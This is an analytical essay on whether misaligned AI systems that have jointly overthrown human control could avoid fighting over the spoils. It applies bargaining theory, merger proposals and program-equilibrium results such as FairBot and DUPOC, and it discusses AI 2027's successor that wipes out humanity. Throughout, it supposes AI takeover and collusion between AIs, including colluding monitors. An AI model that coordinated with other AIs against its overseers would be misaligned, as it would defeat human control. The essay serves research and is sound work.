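# Value handshakes and jointly built successors: could AI systems settle the division of spoils in advance?

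## Why allies fight over the spoils after they win

A value handshake is a hypothetical agreement between AI systems to pursue a mix of their goals, in proportion to their strength, instead of fighting each other. The idea comes from writing on the risks of advanced AI. It addresses an imagined scenario in which several AI systems have jointly overcome human control and must divide the computers, factories, energy supplies and land that people used to control. The systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend, and their goals also differ from one another.

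Human history gives some reason to expect allies to fight each other after they win. Phillips and Wolford (2021), in *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, count twenty-six coalitions that have won wars since 1815. In twelve of them, at least two members later went to war with each other, though the count doesn't show that they fought over the spoils. Hall, in *Balkan Wars 1912-1913*, describes one case where allies did fight over the spoils. Bulgaria and Serbia formed an alliance in March 1912 that included a plan for settling Macedonia's future. They and their partners drove the Ottoman Empire out of most of its European territory, but by the end of June 1913 they were fighting each other over the land they had taken.

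Some writers argue that AI systems could avoid this pattern by reading each other's code, adopting a compromise between their goals, or building a joint successor to serve them all. Whether they are right depends on why allies who lack these options fight, which political scientists have explained in some detail.

### The puzzle of costly fighting

Fighting destroys things that both sides want. Whatever settlement ends a war, the sides could have agreed to it beforehand and kept what the war consumed. Fearon (1995) built a theory on this observation in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. He argued that explaining a war requires explaining why the sides did not strike a bargain. Many scholars had thought it enough to show that each side expected to gain more than it would lose by fighting, but each could have gained still more from a bargain.

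Arguments of this kind describe each party by a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the party values it. Each party acts to maximise its expected utility, the average of these numbers weighted by the probability of each outcome. Suppose two AI systems, A and B, want a prize worth 100 to whichever holds all of it, with half the prize worth 50 and so on. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize, and the fight lowers each side's utility by 10. While A and B are equally strong, each has an even chance of winning, so each values a fight at 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40.

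The two fighting values add up to 80 out of a prize of 100, because a fight would waste the other 20. Any division that gives A between 40 and 60 therefore leaves both parties at least as well off as fighting would. An even split, which the mathematician John Nash's standard bargaining solution also picks, leaves each of them 10 better off. Economists would call the even split Pareto-efficient, meaning that neither party can be made better off without making the other worse off. Fighting is not Pareto-efficient, because both parties would do better with an even split.

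Fearon proves the general version. If A would beat B with probability *p*, and fighting would cost them fractions *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> of the prize, then both prefer peace to war whenever A's share lies between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The proof assumes that the parties recognise that there is a true probability of victory, that they are not risk-seeking, and that the prize can be divided into shares of any size.

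### What keeps the parties from a bargain

Fearon finds three possible obstacles. One is private information. Each party knows more than its rival about its own strength and resolve, and has reason to exaggerate both, because a party that looks strong gets better terms. Suppose A and B each believe, from private evidence, that they would win with probability 0.8. Each then demands at least 70, and no division of 100 can satisfy both. Talking may not help, since a weak party would make the same boasts as a strong one. A party also can't always prove its strength by revealing how it plans to win, because doing so may ruin the plan.

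Another obstacle is that some goods, such as a throne, cannot be divided. Fearon accepts that this could lead to war but doubts that it explains many wars, because parties can usually add side payments, take turns or draw lots. He notes that Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

The main obstacle for a victorious coalition is the commitment problem, in which a deal that all parties prefer to fighting fails because one of them will later gain from breaking it and cannot bind itself now. States face this problem because no authority above them enforces treaties. In Fearon's models of this problem, the parties fight even though they know each other's strength and motives perfectly. Greater intelligence or better information would therefore not remove the problem unless it also gave the parties a new way to bind themselves.

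Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that disputes over indivisible goods are commitment problems too. A war over a throne is already a lottery, but a destructive one, so both claimants would do better to draw lots at the same odds. The same argument applies to parties that like to gamble, which matters here because AI systems may not be as risk-averse as a typical statesman. A deal that both sides prefer to war therefore always exists, provided that fighting destroys something they value. But the loser of the draw has to accept the result. Powell compares the lottery to arbitration between firms, which saves both sides the expense of a trial but is of little use if the loser can go to court afterwards.

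Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory and AI, illustrated this with numbers in 2019, in reply to the suggestion that parties who agree on who would win have no reason to fight. Suppose everyone knows that country A would conquer country B with probability 0.9, and that the war would cost each side $1 trillion. They could instead roll a ten-sided die, with A taking over B on nine of the ten faces, and save $1 trillion each. But if nothing enforces the result, A will attack anyway when it loses the roll. B's chance of being conquered is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so the agreement cuts its chance of avoiding conquest from 10% to 1%. B might instead surrender outright in return for compensation for giving up that 10% chance. That fails too, because A can take the compensation back once it controls B.

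### How victory shifts power

In the die-roll example, A is the stronger party throughout. A winning coalition has a further difficulty, because victory can make one ally stronger relative to the others. This can cause a power shift, which is a change in who would win a fight.

In the earlier example of the prize of 100, A and B are about to win, and both can see that victory will favour A, perhaps because A's copies already run in most of the data centres they are capturing. After they win, A would beat B with probability 0.8.

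| | Before victory | After victory |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning a fight | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| A's value for fighting | 40 | 70 |
| B's value for fighting | 40 | 10 |
| A's share in divisions that avoid a fight | 40 to 60 | 70 to 90 |

A may promise an even split before victory, but afterwards it can get 70 by force and will accept no less. B can then expect at most 30 from any peace, and possibly as little as 10. If B attacks A before victory, while the two are still equal, it can expect 40. So B attacks early, and each side has an expected 40 instead of the 50 a binding promise would have given it.

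B does this because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, as Fearon says of declining states in general. It does not fear that A will attack it. A need not be especially greedy. It would sincerely like to reassure B but has no way to do so.

The arithmetic gives a general condition. Let A's chance of winning rise from *p* to *q*, let the prize be *V*, and let *C*<sub>A</sub> and *C*<sub>B</sub> be the two sides' costs of fighting in the same units. An early strike is worth (1 − *p*)*V* − *C*<sub>B</sub> to B. The most that B can get by waiting is the whole prize less what A could then take by force, or *V* − (*qV* − *C*<sub>A</sub>). The strike is the better choice when

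(*q* − *p*)*V* > *C*<sub>A</sub> + *C*<sub>B</sub>.

In the example, the shift is 30 and the two sides would lose a total of 20 by fighting. If B lets the moment pass, the value it can expect from fighting falls by 30. A can credibly reward B for waiting only with the 20 that peace saves, so even if A gave B all of it, B would not recover the full 30.

If victory raised A's chance only to 0.6, A would settle for 50 afterwards. B could then hope for up to 50, and might reasonably wait. When fighting is less destructive, a smaller shift is enough to make B strike. If each side lost 2 in a fight instead of 10, a rise in A's chance from 0.5 to 0.55 would be enough. A conflict between AI systems that consisted mostly of hacking and quick surrender might destroy very little, so a small shift could set it off.

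Powell derives the same condition for parties who divide a stream of benefits over many periods. Bargaining breaks down if, from one period to the next, the amount the rising party can secure by force grows by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the total to be divided minus what each side could already secure by force. The speed of the shift therefore matters as well as its size. If the rising party grows slowly, it can compensate its rival by handing over some or all of each period's benefits while the rival is still strong enough to insist on them, but if it grows within a single period, it can offer only that period's benefits and a promise of more later.

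Two further cases meet this condition. In the first, attacking has an advantage over defending. If whichever system attacks first wins with probability 0.65, A and B would each need 55 out of 100 to hold back, so no split satisfies both, and whichever one chooses to talk gives the other the chance to attack first. In the second, the spoils are themselves a source of strength, as strategic territory is for states and data centres and chip factories presumably would be for AI systems. Each concession then weakens the party that makes it before the next round of talks. Powell reports that, as Fearon proved in later work, the parties never fight if strength changes smoothly with the amount conceded. Instead, one of them keeps conceding, each time on terms that leave it indifferent between yielding and war. Fighting can break out when a single concession changes strength abruptly.

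Peace can also fail without any shift in power. Powell points out that a division may hold only because both sides stay armed, which uses up resources in every period. A party may prefer to try once to eliminate its rival if it expects to lose less that way than by deterring the rival forever. Powell treats this as a separate mechanism, and it would matter most to parties that care a great deal about the distant future.

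### Why total victory makes matters worse

In Phillips and Wolford's model, a power shift inside a winning coalition undermines the postwar settlement, but a defeated enemy that remains dangerous can hold the settlement together by making the winners' promises to each other more credible. Their data on former partners fit the model: shifting power is associated with a higher probability of war between them only where the defeated side is not too powerful. If this carries over to AI systems, a coalition that left humanity able to recover would be more stable than one that defeated it completely, because complete defeat would remove the common enemy.

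The shifts in power might also be larger than those between states. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model to conflict between AI systems and people. He expects commitment problems there because AI capabilities grow quickly and sometimes jump when systems get more data and computing power, and a system that improves its own design could pull ahead even faster. He does not discuss wars among AI systems, but his reasons apply at least as well to two of them when one gets more of the captured hardware. He adds that bargaining models stop being useful once the gap in power is extreme, because fighting would do the stronger side almost no harm. An ally in B's position would then have almost nothing to bargain with.

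People have found ways to enforce promises without a higher authority, but most of them depend on conditions that total victory removes. Rulers used to exchange hostages so that whoever broke a treaty would lose someone dear to them. After victory, the stronger ally may be able to seize its hostage back, and if the hostage is software, its owner can keep a copy. Buffer zones slow an attack and reduce the advantage of striking first, but they require ground that neither side holds and do little against an attack through computer networks. Even a perfect buffer would not stop A from using its new position to demand better terms.

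Once the winners have defeated the only other power, no outside guarantor is left to punish whichever party breaks the agreement. In a coalition of many AI systems, other members might act as guarantors if enough of them would side with the victim and were strong enough to make a difference, but their promise to do so would also have to be enforced.

An ally has less reason to cheat a partner it must deal with again. Fearon illustrates the limit of this restraint with two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. However long they expect to be neighbours, neither can count on retaliating, because the one betrayed would be dead. After victory, B is in a similar position if A can eliminate it in one fight.

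The strongest remaining remedy is compensation, an old diplomatic practice in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. Fearon interprets it as a way for a rising party to avoid a preventive attack by giving away part of its new strength. In the running example, A would have to give up enough to keep its chance of winning at or below 0.7, so that B would no longer gain by striking early. A might do this by handing over captured hardware, but it would have to do so before it gained its advantage, and B would need some way to tell that A wasn't hiding any further advantage.

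## Four ways AI systems might bind themselves to a division

Compensation leaves both allies in place with separate goals, so each must keep watching the other. Some writers have proposed more drastic plans, in which the AI systems change their own goals or hand everything to a new system with the goals they agreed on. These writers often call such plans "merging", but the word covers several arrangements that require different things of the parties.

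### Two firms and two AIs

An early version of the idea appeared in *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008), a post to a mailing list about advanced AI. It likened two AIs that want to cooperate to two companies that can either trade or merge. If the companies trade, they pay to negotiate and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these costs, but for as long as the merged firm exists, it has higher agency costs, which are the losses that arise when the people who run a firm pursue their own interests instead of the owners'.

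Dai argued that merging would be much more attractive for AIs. In such a merger, two AIs create a third that tries to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. AIs that traded instead would face the same kinds of transaction costs as companies. But an AI that pursues exactly what its makers agreed on has no private interests, so nobody has to supervise it. Its makers need to check it only once, while they build it. Dai thought this much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

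The comparison is plausible, though Dai offered it as an impression, without an argument. An existing AI controls its own hardware and could display one program while running another, whereas two parties who assemble a machine together can both watch every part go in. Watching is less informative if the new machine is a neural network. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers it learns in training, and the makers could observe all of that training and still not know what the finished system will pursue. If they misjudge it, Dai's agency cost returns and is worse, because the makers have already given away the means to correct the system.

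Dai thought AIs could merge easily, and so guessed that any society of them might voluntarily merge into a singleton, a single agent with no rivals, that would maximise a weighted average of all their original utility functions. Dai also considered minds that cannot merge but can modify themselves. A group of them could all adopt the same combined utility function, which should work just as well if someone, such as a trusted third party, can verify and enforce the change. Dai thought this process might stop once only two blocs are left, because no third party would remain to do so.

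That doubt applies directly to two victorious allies, who would be in this position from the start, but not in the same way to a jointly built AI, because the two parties do the checking themselves. Dai soon found a separate difficulty, and *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) gave examples of AIs that would gain from cooperating but would refuse a merger based on a weighted average.

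### Paperclips and thumbtacks

The term "value handshake" comes from *The Hour I First Believed* (Alexander, 2018), a half-joking essay about God written for April Fools' Day. The essay uses "values handshakes" to mean a proposed form of trade between superintelligences, which are AIs far more capable than people. In its example, humans build an AI that wants to convert the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants to convert it into thumbtacks. The two AIs meet somewhere between the two galaxies.

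Alexander lists several reasons for them not to fight. Either AI might lose and be wiped out. Weapons would use up resources that could have become paperclips or thumbtacks. The winner might be left so weak that a third party could destroy it, and the loser might do something terrible out of spite, even destroy the universe. Both might also be able to predict who would win, which would make the war unnecessary.

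The two AIs could sign a treaty that gives each of them half the universe. But Alexander thinks superintelligences that trusted each other would have a better option. If both agree that the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning a war, each could replace its own programming with a "child" superintelligence, agreed in advance, that tries to make paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. (A weighted average of the two utility functions might not produce such a mix.) The child could put every resource to its best use without trade, and it would present a united front to outsiders.

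This story depends mainly on the two AIs trusting each other. Agreeing about who would win does not by itself prevent a war, as Dai's die-roll example showed. Alexander describes what the AIs would do if they could rely on each other's promises, but does not explain how they could come to rely on them.

Dai returned to the subject in 2019 in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, arguing more broadly that AIs will probably be able to coordinate much more easily than humans can, and on a larger scale. Merging utility functions was one example of how. Dai also drew consequences for the rule of law and for human control of AI. In the discussion that followed, Dai wrote that the AIs could each change their own utility function in a way the others can verify, or they could build a successor and give it control of their resources. Dai described the two methods as equivalent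 and added that humans can't do this.

Some readers thought that humans can, up to a point. Parents shape what their children value and eventually leave them their property. Dai replied that parents usually hand over their resources as late as possible, while AIs in this scheme would do so as soon as possible, which suggests that people don't have children mainly to coordinate. Another reader mentioned noble families who arranged marriages to avoid conflict. This is a closer parallel, since an heir would belong to both families, but neither family could specify what the heir would want.

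### The arrangements and their demands

Dai's two methods may lead to the same outcome if everything works, but they can fail in different ways. Two other arrangements leave the parties' goals unchanged. This section defines all four separately, using the allies A and B from the earlier example.

**Conditional commitments.** A and B keep their own goals and shares of the spoils. Each binds itself to respect the other's share if the other does the same. It might do this by running a program that inspects the other's program before deciding how to act.

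**Mutual rewriting.** A and B combine their utility functions into a single compromise function, and each adopts it in place of its own. They remain separate systems, with their own hardware and memories, but they now have the same goals.

**A joint successor.** A and B build a new AI that pursues the compromise, transfer all their assets to it and shut down. *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story and published in April 2025, has an ending of this kind. An American and a Chinese AI, both misaligned, persuade their governments to replace them with a "consensus" successor. It is supposed to serve both countries, but it serves a compromise between the two AIs and later wipes out humanity.

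**A treaty-enforcing AI.** A and B build a new AI whose only task is to police an agreed division, while they continue to exist and pursue their own goals. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up to that story, three AIs divide up outer space. One takes half, another takes a quarter, and the third looks after the remaining quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies. The three together design a fourth AI, which enforces the division.

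Both stories call the jointly built AI Consensus-1, although it replaces its makers in one and polices them in the other. *AI 2027* also mentions a hybrid, in which the new AI replaces both originals but must always obey a treaty instead of pursuing a blend of their goals.

| Arrangement | What each party must verify | What the parties can't undo | Who survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional commitments | That the program it reads really controls the other party, and will go on doing so | Little, unless they lock their programs | Both parties, with their own goals |
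| Mutual rewriting | That the other party has changed its goals and kept no unchanged copy | The loss of their original goals | Both systems, with one shared goal |
| Joint successor | That the new AI will pursue the compromise, and that the other party hands over everything | The transfer of assets and the shutdown | Neither party, though the compromise includes some of what each wanted |
| Treaty-enforcing AI | That the enforcer will police the division and do nothing else, and that it is strong enough to do so | The creation of an enforcer that they can't switch off | Both parties, with their own goals, alongside the enforcer |

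The arrangements also deal differently with the power shift that made B attack early, in which victory raises A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8. Mutual rewriting and a joint successor both remove the motive to cheat. Under mutual rewriting, A would still become stronger, but this would be harmless because A would use its strength for a goal that B now shares. A joint successor removes the problem more thoroughly, because no separate A remains to grow stronger.

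Conditional commitments do not remove that motive. After victory, A would still prefer 70 to 50, so its promise has to bind every later version of A, including more capable redesigns. B must be able to confirm that it does before the victory, while B can still fight on equal terms.

A treaty-enforcing AI leaves the motive in place too, but makes cheating unprofitable. In the same example, A would get 50 from an even split. A would still lose 10 by fighting, so it gains by attacking only if its chance of winning is above 0.6. The enforcer therefore only has to reduce A's chance from 0.8 to 0.6 or less, and keep it there as A grows. If A lost only 2 by fighting, the limit would be 0.52. A very powerful enforcer is itself a danger, since an AI that can overpower either party can also rob both. A and B would have to check its goals about as carefully as those of a joint successor.

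In AI Futures Project's story, such an enforcer has to run on most of the world's AI chips, so new chips that can run nothing else must be manufactured, which takes nearly a year. Until the chips are ready, the parties hold the deal together by crude means that inspectors can easily check, such as shutting down about 90% of the world's computing power for AI. Even at the end, the three AIs are not entirely confident that they have built the agreement into the enforcer's goals. The story's details are invented, and its author says that a version in which the deal collapses is also plausible. But the delay points to a real difficulty, because the parties need the enforcer most while power is shifting quickly, which is also when they have the least time to build it.

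An irreversible step turns a promise into a commitment, but it also makes mistakes permanent. If a treaty-enforcing AI turns out to have a flaw, its makers still exist and might be able to repair it if they can overpower it together. A joint successor replaces its makers, so if it has the same flaw, nobody who wanted the original compromise is left to repair it. *AI 2027* treats building such a successor as impossible today but easy once someone has solved the problem of controlling the goals of superintelligent AIs. Two AIs that built one before solving that problem would be giving up everything they had for a system whose goals they could not predict.

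"Merging" sometimes means a weaker tie than any of these. Earlier in the AI Futures Project story, two AIs form what the author compares to a corporate merger, with hundreds of thousands of copies of both working throughout one Chinese company. Neither has changed its goals or bound itself to anything. The author explains that each would do best to cooperate as long as that benefits it and to turn on the other once it could seize power alone. The partnership lasts because neither ever gains the power to do that, and it would end if a victory made one of them strong enough.

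### What a merger gains over a treaty

A simple numerical example can test Alexander's claim that a single agent would use resources better than two neighbours. Suppose the paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI are equally strong and have captured two regions, one in the north and one in the south, each with 100 units of raw material. A unit from the north makes one paperclip or half a thumbtack, while a unit from the south makes one thumbtack or half a paperclip.

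If they cut each region in half, the paperclip AI makes 50 paperclips from its northern material and 25 from its southern material, for a total of 75. The other AI likewise makes 75 thumbtacks. A single agent that cared about both products would use the whole north for paperclips and the whole south for thumbtacks, making 100 of each.

Both AIs gain a third more of what they want, but they don't need to merge to get it. After cutting the regions in half, the paperclip AI could swap its 50 southern units for the other's 50 northern units, and again they would make 100 of each product. They could also have divided the territory along the border between the regions from the start. A merger's advantage over a treaty is exactly the cost of trading, which in this example can't exceed 25 of each product, because beyond that the AIs would do better not to trade.

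Trade between former allies might well be difficult. One side may have to deliver first and hope that the other follows. If the north also contains the chip factories, the swap makes the paperclip AI stronger, and it may then take the south as well. The two may also not know, when they sign the treaty, which material suits which product, and whichever finds out first has a reason to hide it and demand better terms. A single agent would have none of these problems. It also wouldn't need to guard a border, so it would save the resources consumed by permanent deterrence, a burden that Powell counts among the causes of war. The AIs must weigh these advantages against the effort of building and checking the joint agent, and the risk that it turns out wrong.

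### Is merging just efficient bargaining?

Trade without transaction costs does as well as a merger, which suggests an objection that one reader put to Dai in 2019. The reader was referring to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that parties who can bargain without such costs will reach an efficient outcome whoever owned what at the start. If the parties can use lotteries, every Pareto-efficient outcome maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, so to say that two AIs will adopt a compromise utility function is only to say that they will bargain well. People try to do that too, and fall short because of obstacles such as private information. The objection is that describing the bargain as a merger does not remove those obstacles.

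Two AIs behave like one only if they can hold each other to their agreements. Others have gone further and claimed that the ability to communicate already makes two AIs indistinguishable from one AI with a different utility function. But A and B can talk as much as they like, and they still fight before the victory and do worse than they would from an even split. No single agent that gave any importance to both goals would choose that outcome.

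Dai had answered a similar criticism in an earlier discussion. A reader asked what anyone gains by calling two cooperating machines one machine, since they would still have to agree on terms. Dai accepted that merging doesn't make bargaining easier, but said its purpose was to eliminate courts by letting the AIs enforce whatever agreement they reach without a trusted third party. Dai also conjectured that AIs that can securely merge and AIs that can read each other's code could enforce the same agreements. If so, the choice among the arrangements depends more on which ones the parties can verify than on which deals each arrangement can support.

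Even on this answer, the objection is partly right. A compromise utility function describes the outcome of an efficient bargain, and economists could describe that long before anyone thought of merging AIs. The proposal adds a way to reach that outcome, which works only as well as the technology it relies on, and Dai assumed that technology for the sake of argument.

Participants in the exchange also separate two problems. The parties must bargain over which of the many efficient outcomes to aim for, and they must enforce their agreement so that no one cheats. People who have worked on the idea disagree about which is harder. Dai thinks enforcement is usually the larger obstacle among humans. He gives the example of large companies, which lose a great deal to shirking and internal politics because no one can enforce an agreement to stop. A critic replied that children fighting over a toy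 and couples arguing about the dishes can't agree on terms in the first place. Another contributor thinks enforcement is easy enough for AIs and bargaining is the hard part, because repeated attempts to define a fair choice among efficient outcomes have failed.

For A and B, enforcement is the more urgent of the two, because the even split already gives them an obvious fair division.

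## Promises that depend on reading the other side's code

Conditional commitments rely on each party's program reading the other's before either acts, so that a party's plan to cheat is visible in its code. Theorists have studied such programs since the 1980s, mostly in a small game that models the temptation to attack first.

### A game played by programs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Allies A and B face this dilemma in the earlier case where whichever system attacks first wins with probability 0.65. Cooperating means honouring an even split, and defecting means attacking.

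| | B honours the split | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A honours the split | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 25, B gets 55 |
| A attacks | A gets 55, B gets 25 | A gets 40, B gets 40 |

If B honours the split, A gets 55 by attacking and 50 by honouring it. If B attacks, A gets 40 by attacking and 25 by honouring it. A therefore attacks in either case, B does the same, and each gets 40.

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which the players let programs choose for them. Each player submits a program, which receives the text of the other player's program as input and outputs an action (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*). A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other's stayed the same.

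When each program can read the other's code, a party that switches to a treacherous program may also change what the other program does. A's attack would catch B unprepared in the ordinary game, but here B's program has already read the code that plans it.

The definition also makes the strong assumption that each party submits its program once and that this program then acts for it. Reading a party's code would not bind that party if it could show one program and run another, or replace its program after the other side had read it.

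### Cooperating only with an exact copy

CliqueBot, the simplest program that can sustain cooperation, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If A and B both submit it, they honour the split and get 50 each. If A submits anything else, B's CliqueBot attacks and A gets at most 40. Neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) point out in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that CliqueBot is brittle, because two versions that behave identically but differ by a single character will defect against each other. The paper compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to work out in advance which ones to include.

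This would be a small problem for A and B at the start, since they could write the program together, but it could become serious later. If their programs checked each other again after the victory, and B had fixed a bug in the meantime, the texts would no longer match, and A's promise would lapse just when A wanted to be free of it.

### Cooperating on proof

A more flexible program bases its choice on what the other program will do, however that program is written. Barasz and colleagues studied FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Their FairBot can search through proofs of any length. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) analysed a version that a real computer could run, because it checks proofs only up to a fixed length. They call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof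 of cooperation".

Nobody can exploit DUPOC if its proof system proves only true statements. It cooperates only after proving that the other side will cooperate, so it never honours a deal that the other side is about to break.

When DUPOC meets itself, both copies cooperate, provided that the length limit is high enough. This outcome is harder to predict because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on whether the other can prove that the first will, and so on. It can therefore seem that the search must run out, leaving both to defect. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty over several talks what would happen, and around 95% predicted defection.

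The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. Anyone who reads the programs can see that if P has a short enough proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, so P would be true. Löb showed that whenever a formal system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P.

His argument uses a sentence, S, that refers to itself: "If S has a proof, then both programs cooperate." Logicians can build such sentences by coding sentences and proofs as numbers, which the language of arithmetic can describe. Leaving aside the limits on length, the argument goes as follows.

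1. Suppose that S has a proof.
2. Checking a proof is a mechanical task, and the system can reproduce the check. It can therefore also prove the statement "S has a proof".
3. S itself is the statement that if S has a proof, both programs cooperate. Combining this with step 2 gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
4. Both programs find that proof, so they cooperate.
5. Steps 1 to 4 establish that if S has a proof, both programs cooperate. But that is S, so these steps are a proof of S.
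6. Since S now has a proof, steps 2 to 4 apply, and both programs do cooperate.

The argument relies only on the fact that each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. It doesn't trace one program's search through the other's, so there is no infinite regress.

The same reasoning can also produce mutual defection. Critch and colleagues describe a mirror image of DUPOC called CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection", which cooperates by default and defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies of CUPOD nevertheless defect against each other if the limit on their proof search is high enough, because a prediction of defection fulfils itself in the same way. The parties therefore have to make cooperation the action that requires a proof.

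Proof-based cooperation is much less brittle than CliqueBot. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains, two FairBots reason about each other's behaviour rather than each other's syntax. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, or use different proof systems that share enough common ground. The result also doesn't require certainty. Critch and colleagues give a version that looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with probability at least *q* and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability *q* itself. Two copies then both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, which is 0.9 when *q* is 0.95.

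FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, which Barasz and colleagues consider a waste, since it could exploit them at no risk. Their PrudentBot therefore also requires proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but exploits unconditional cooperators. To get a partner of this kind to honour a deal, an ally would have to show that it was willing to fight a cheat.

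The main practical obstacle is finding the proofs. Searching through every possible text takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that two programs could finish in a fraction of a second if the first text they checked happened to be the right proof, and that allies who had negotiated beforehand could agree on which proof to try first. This helps only if a proof exists, and Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

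### Cooperating after a simulation

A program could instead run the other program and see what it does. But if both do this, each simulation starts another, and neither program finishes. Cooper and colleagues describe a simple remedy that Caspar Oesterheld published in 2019. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates without looking at the opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's response to it and copies that response.

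Suppose A and B both submit this program with ε set to 0.05. Each simulation has a 5% chance of being the last, so the chain ends after an average of 19 simulations. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier program copies the choice of the one it simulated, so A and B both cooperate.

This method carries a small risk of exploitation. Oesterheld's program cooperates 5% of the time even against a program that always attacks, so the attacker receives 0.05 × 55 + 0.95 × 40 = 40.75 on average, well below the 50 it would get by honouring the split. The method is easy to implement and, unlike proof, works on programs that nobody can interpret.

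Simulating the other side's program does not extend easily to larger coalitions. With three parties, each program would have to simulate two others, and the number of simulations could grow without end. A party could simulate one ally chosen at random, but if it saw that ally defect, it might not know whether the ally was cheating or punishing a third party that had cheated first.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by treating the simulations as rounds of an imaginary repeated game. Each program draws a round number at random and simulates all the programs in the earlier rounds, which guarantees that the process ends. If the programs share a source of random numbers, they can sustain any outcome that the players could jointly produce and that gives each player strictly more than the others could hold it down to. Without shared random numbers, they can sustain fewer outcomes, and Cooper and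 colleagues prove that no simulating program can then achieve everything that text-comparing programs can. An important exception is games in which each player's utility is the sum of separate effects from each player's action.

### Why readable code does not choose the split

Tennenholtz proved that text-comparing programs can sustain a very wide range of outcomes. Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems. His applies to any outcome that the players can produce by choosing their actions independently, as long as each player gets at least its minimax value, the lowest payoff that the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. (The theorem restricts the programs so that they always finish running.)

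In the game between A and B, each can guarantee itself 40 by attacking. If their programs could agree on any division, not only an even one, every division that gave each of them between 40 and 60 could be stable. Suppose A's program accepts 59 for A and 41 for B, and attacks any program that refuses these terms. B's best reply is to accept, because 41 is more than 40. If the roles are reversed, B gets 59. Both outcomes are program equilibria, and the theory gives no reason to expect either one over the other, or over an even split.

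It doesn't rule out war either. If both parties submit programs that always attack, neither gains by changing its own, so this is also an equilibrium.

Threats can widen the range further. If each side could do enough damage to hold the other to 10 or less, divisions as lopsided as 90 to 10 could become stable. A threat to ruin the prize is hard to believe when carrying it out would also hurt the party making it, but a program that can't reconsider makes the threat credible. So the technology that lets A and B bind themselves to a fair deal would also let either of them demand an unfair one, and commitments made in haste might be incompatible.

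### What must stay true after the victory

A and B also face a harder problem than the Prisoner's Dilemma, because A's temptation is greatest after the victory, when it could get 70 by force. Suppose that before the victory each submits a program that will honour an even split permanently if and only if the other's program will do the same. This rule is equally consistent with both sides honouring the split and with both attacking, so it needs one of the designs above to make it precise.

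If A submits such a program, it gets 50. It might instead submit one that honours the split until the victory and then demands 70. B's program would find this in the code and attack at once, while the two are still equal, and A would get 40. A therefore does better to submit the program that keeps to the split.

After the victory, the condition in A's program no longer restrains A. If A broke the deal and B fought back, A could still expect 70. By then A keeps its promise only because it can't change its program.

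For the deal to bind, the program that B read must control A's later versions and everything else A can fight with, including the captured data centres. A must be unable to edit the program or work around it. The program must also define an even split in a way that still makes sense if the spoils differ from what the parties expected. Otherwise, A could break the deal in substance while following its rule to the letter. The condition about B's program must also be robust enough that a harmless repair to B's code doesn't release A.

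### How much each side must be able to see

In practice an ally would probably see only part of the other's program, or only test results. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) studied how much of the theory still holds in that case. Unlike A and B, who want to cooperate, they want to know when AI agents that are supposed to check one another would collude, so cooperation between the programs in their work represents something humans would want to prevent.

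Duclaux and colleagues began by putting the theory of programs like DUPOC into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The work took about two months and produced about 159,000 lines. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of them, while the researchers designed the definitions and the statements to prove. Critch and colleagues had assumed that their proof system could check its own proofs with little work. Duclaux and colleagues specified an actual system and proved a weaker bound on how much work this takes, which is still enough for two copies of DUPOC to cooperate.

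Duclaux and colleagues also settled what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Critch and colleagues had conjectured in 2022 that DUPOC would defect and CUPOD would cooperate, but could not prove it. The programs look the same except that "cooperate" and "defect" are exchanged, but it wasn't clear that the proof system treated the two words alike. In the system that Duclaux and colleagues built, exchanging the words turns every valid proof into another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. Since nobody can exploit DUPOC, it must be the one that defects, whatever the length limit. In the game between A and B, a party using CUPOD with a partner using DUPOC would get 25, and the partner would get 55.

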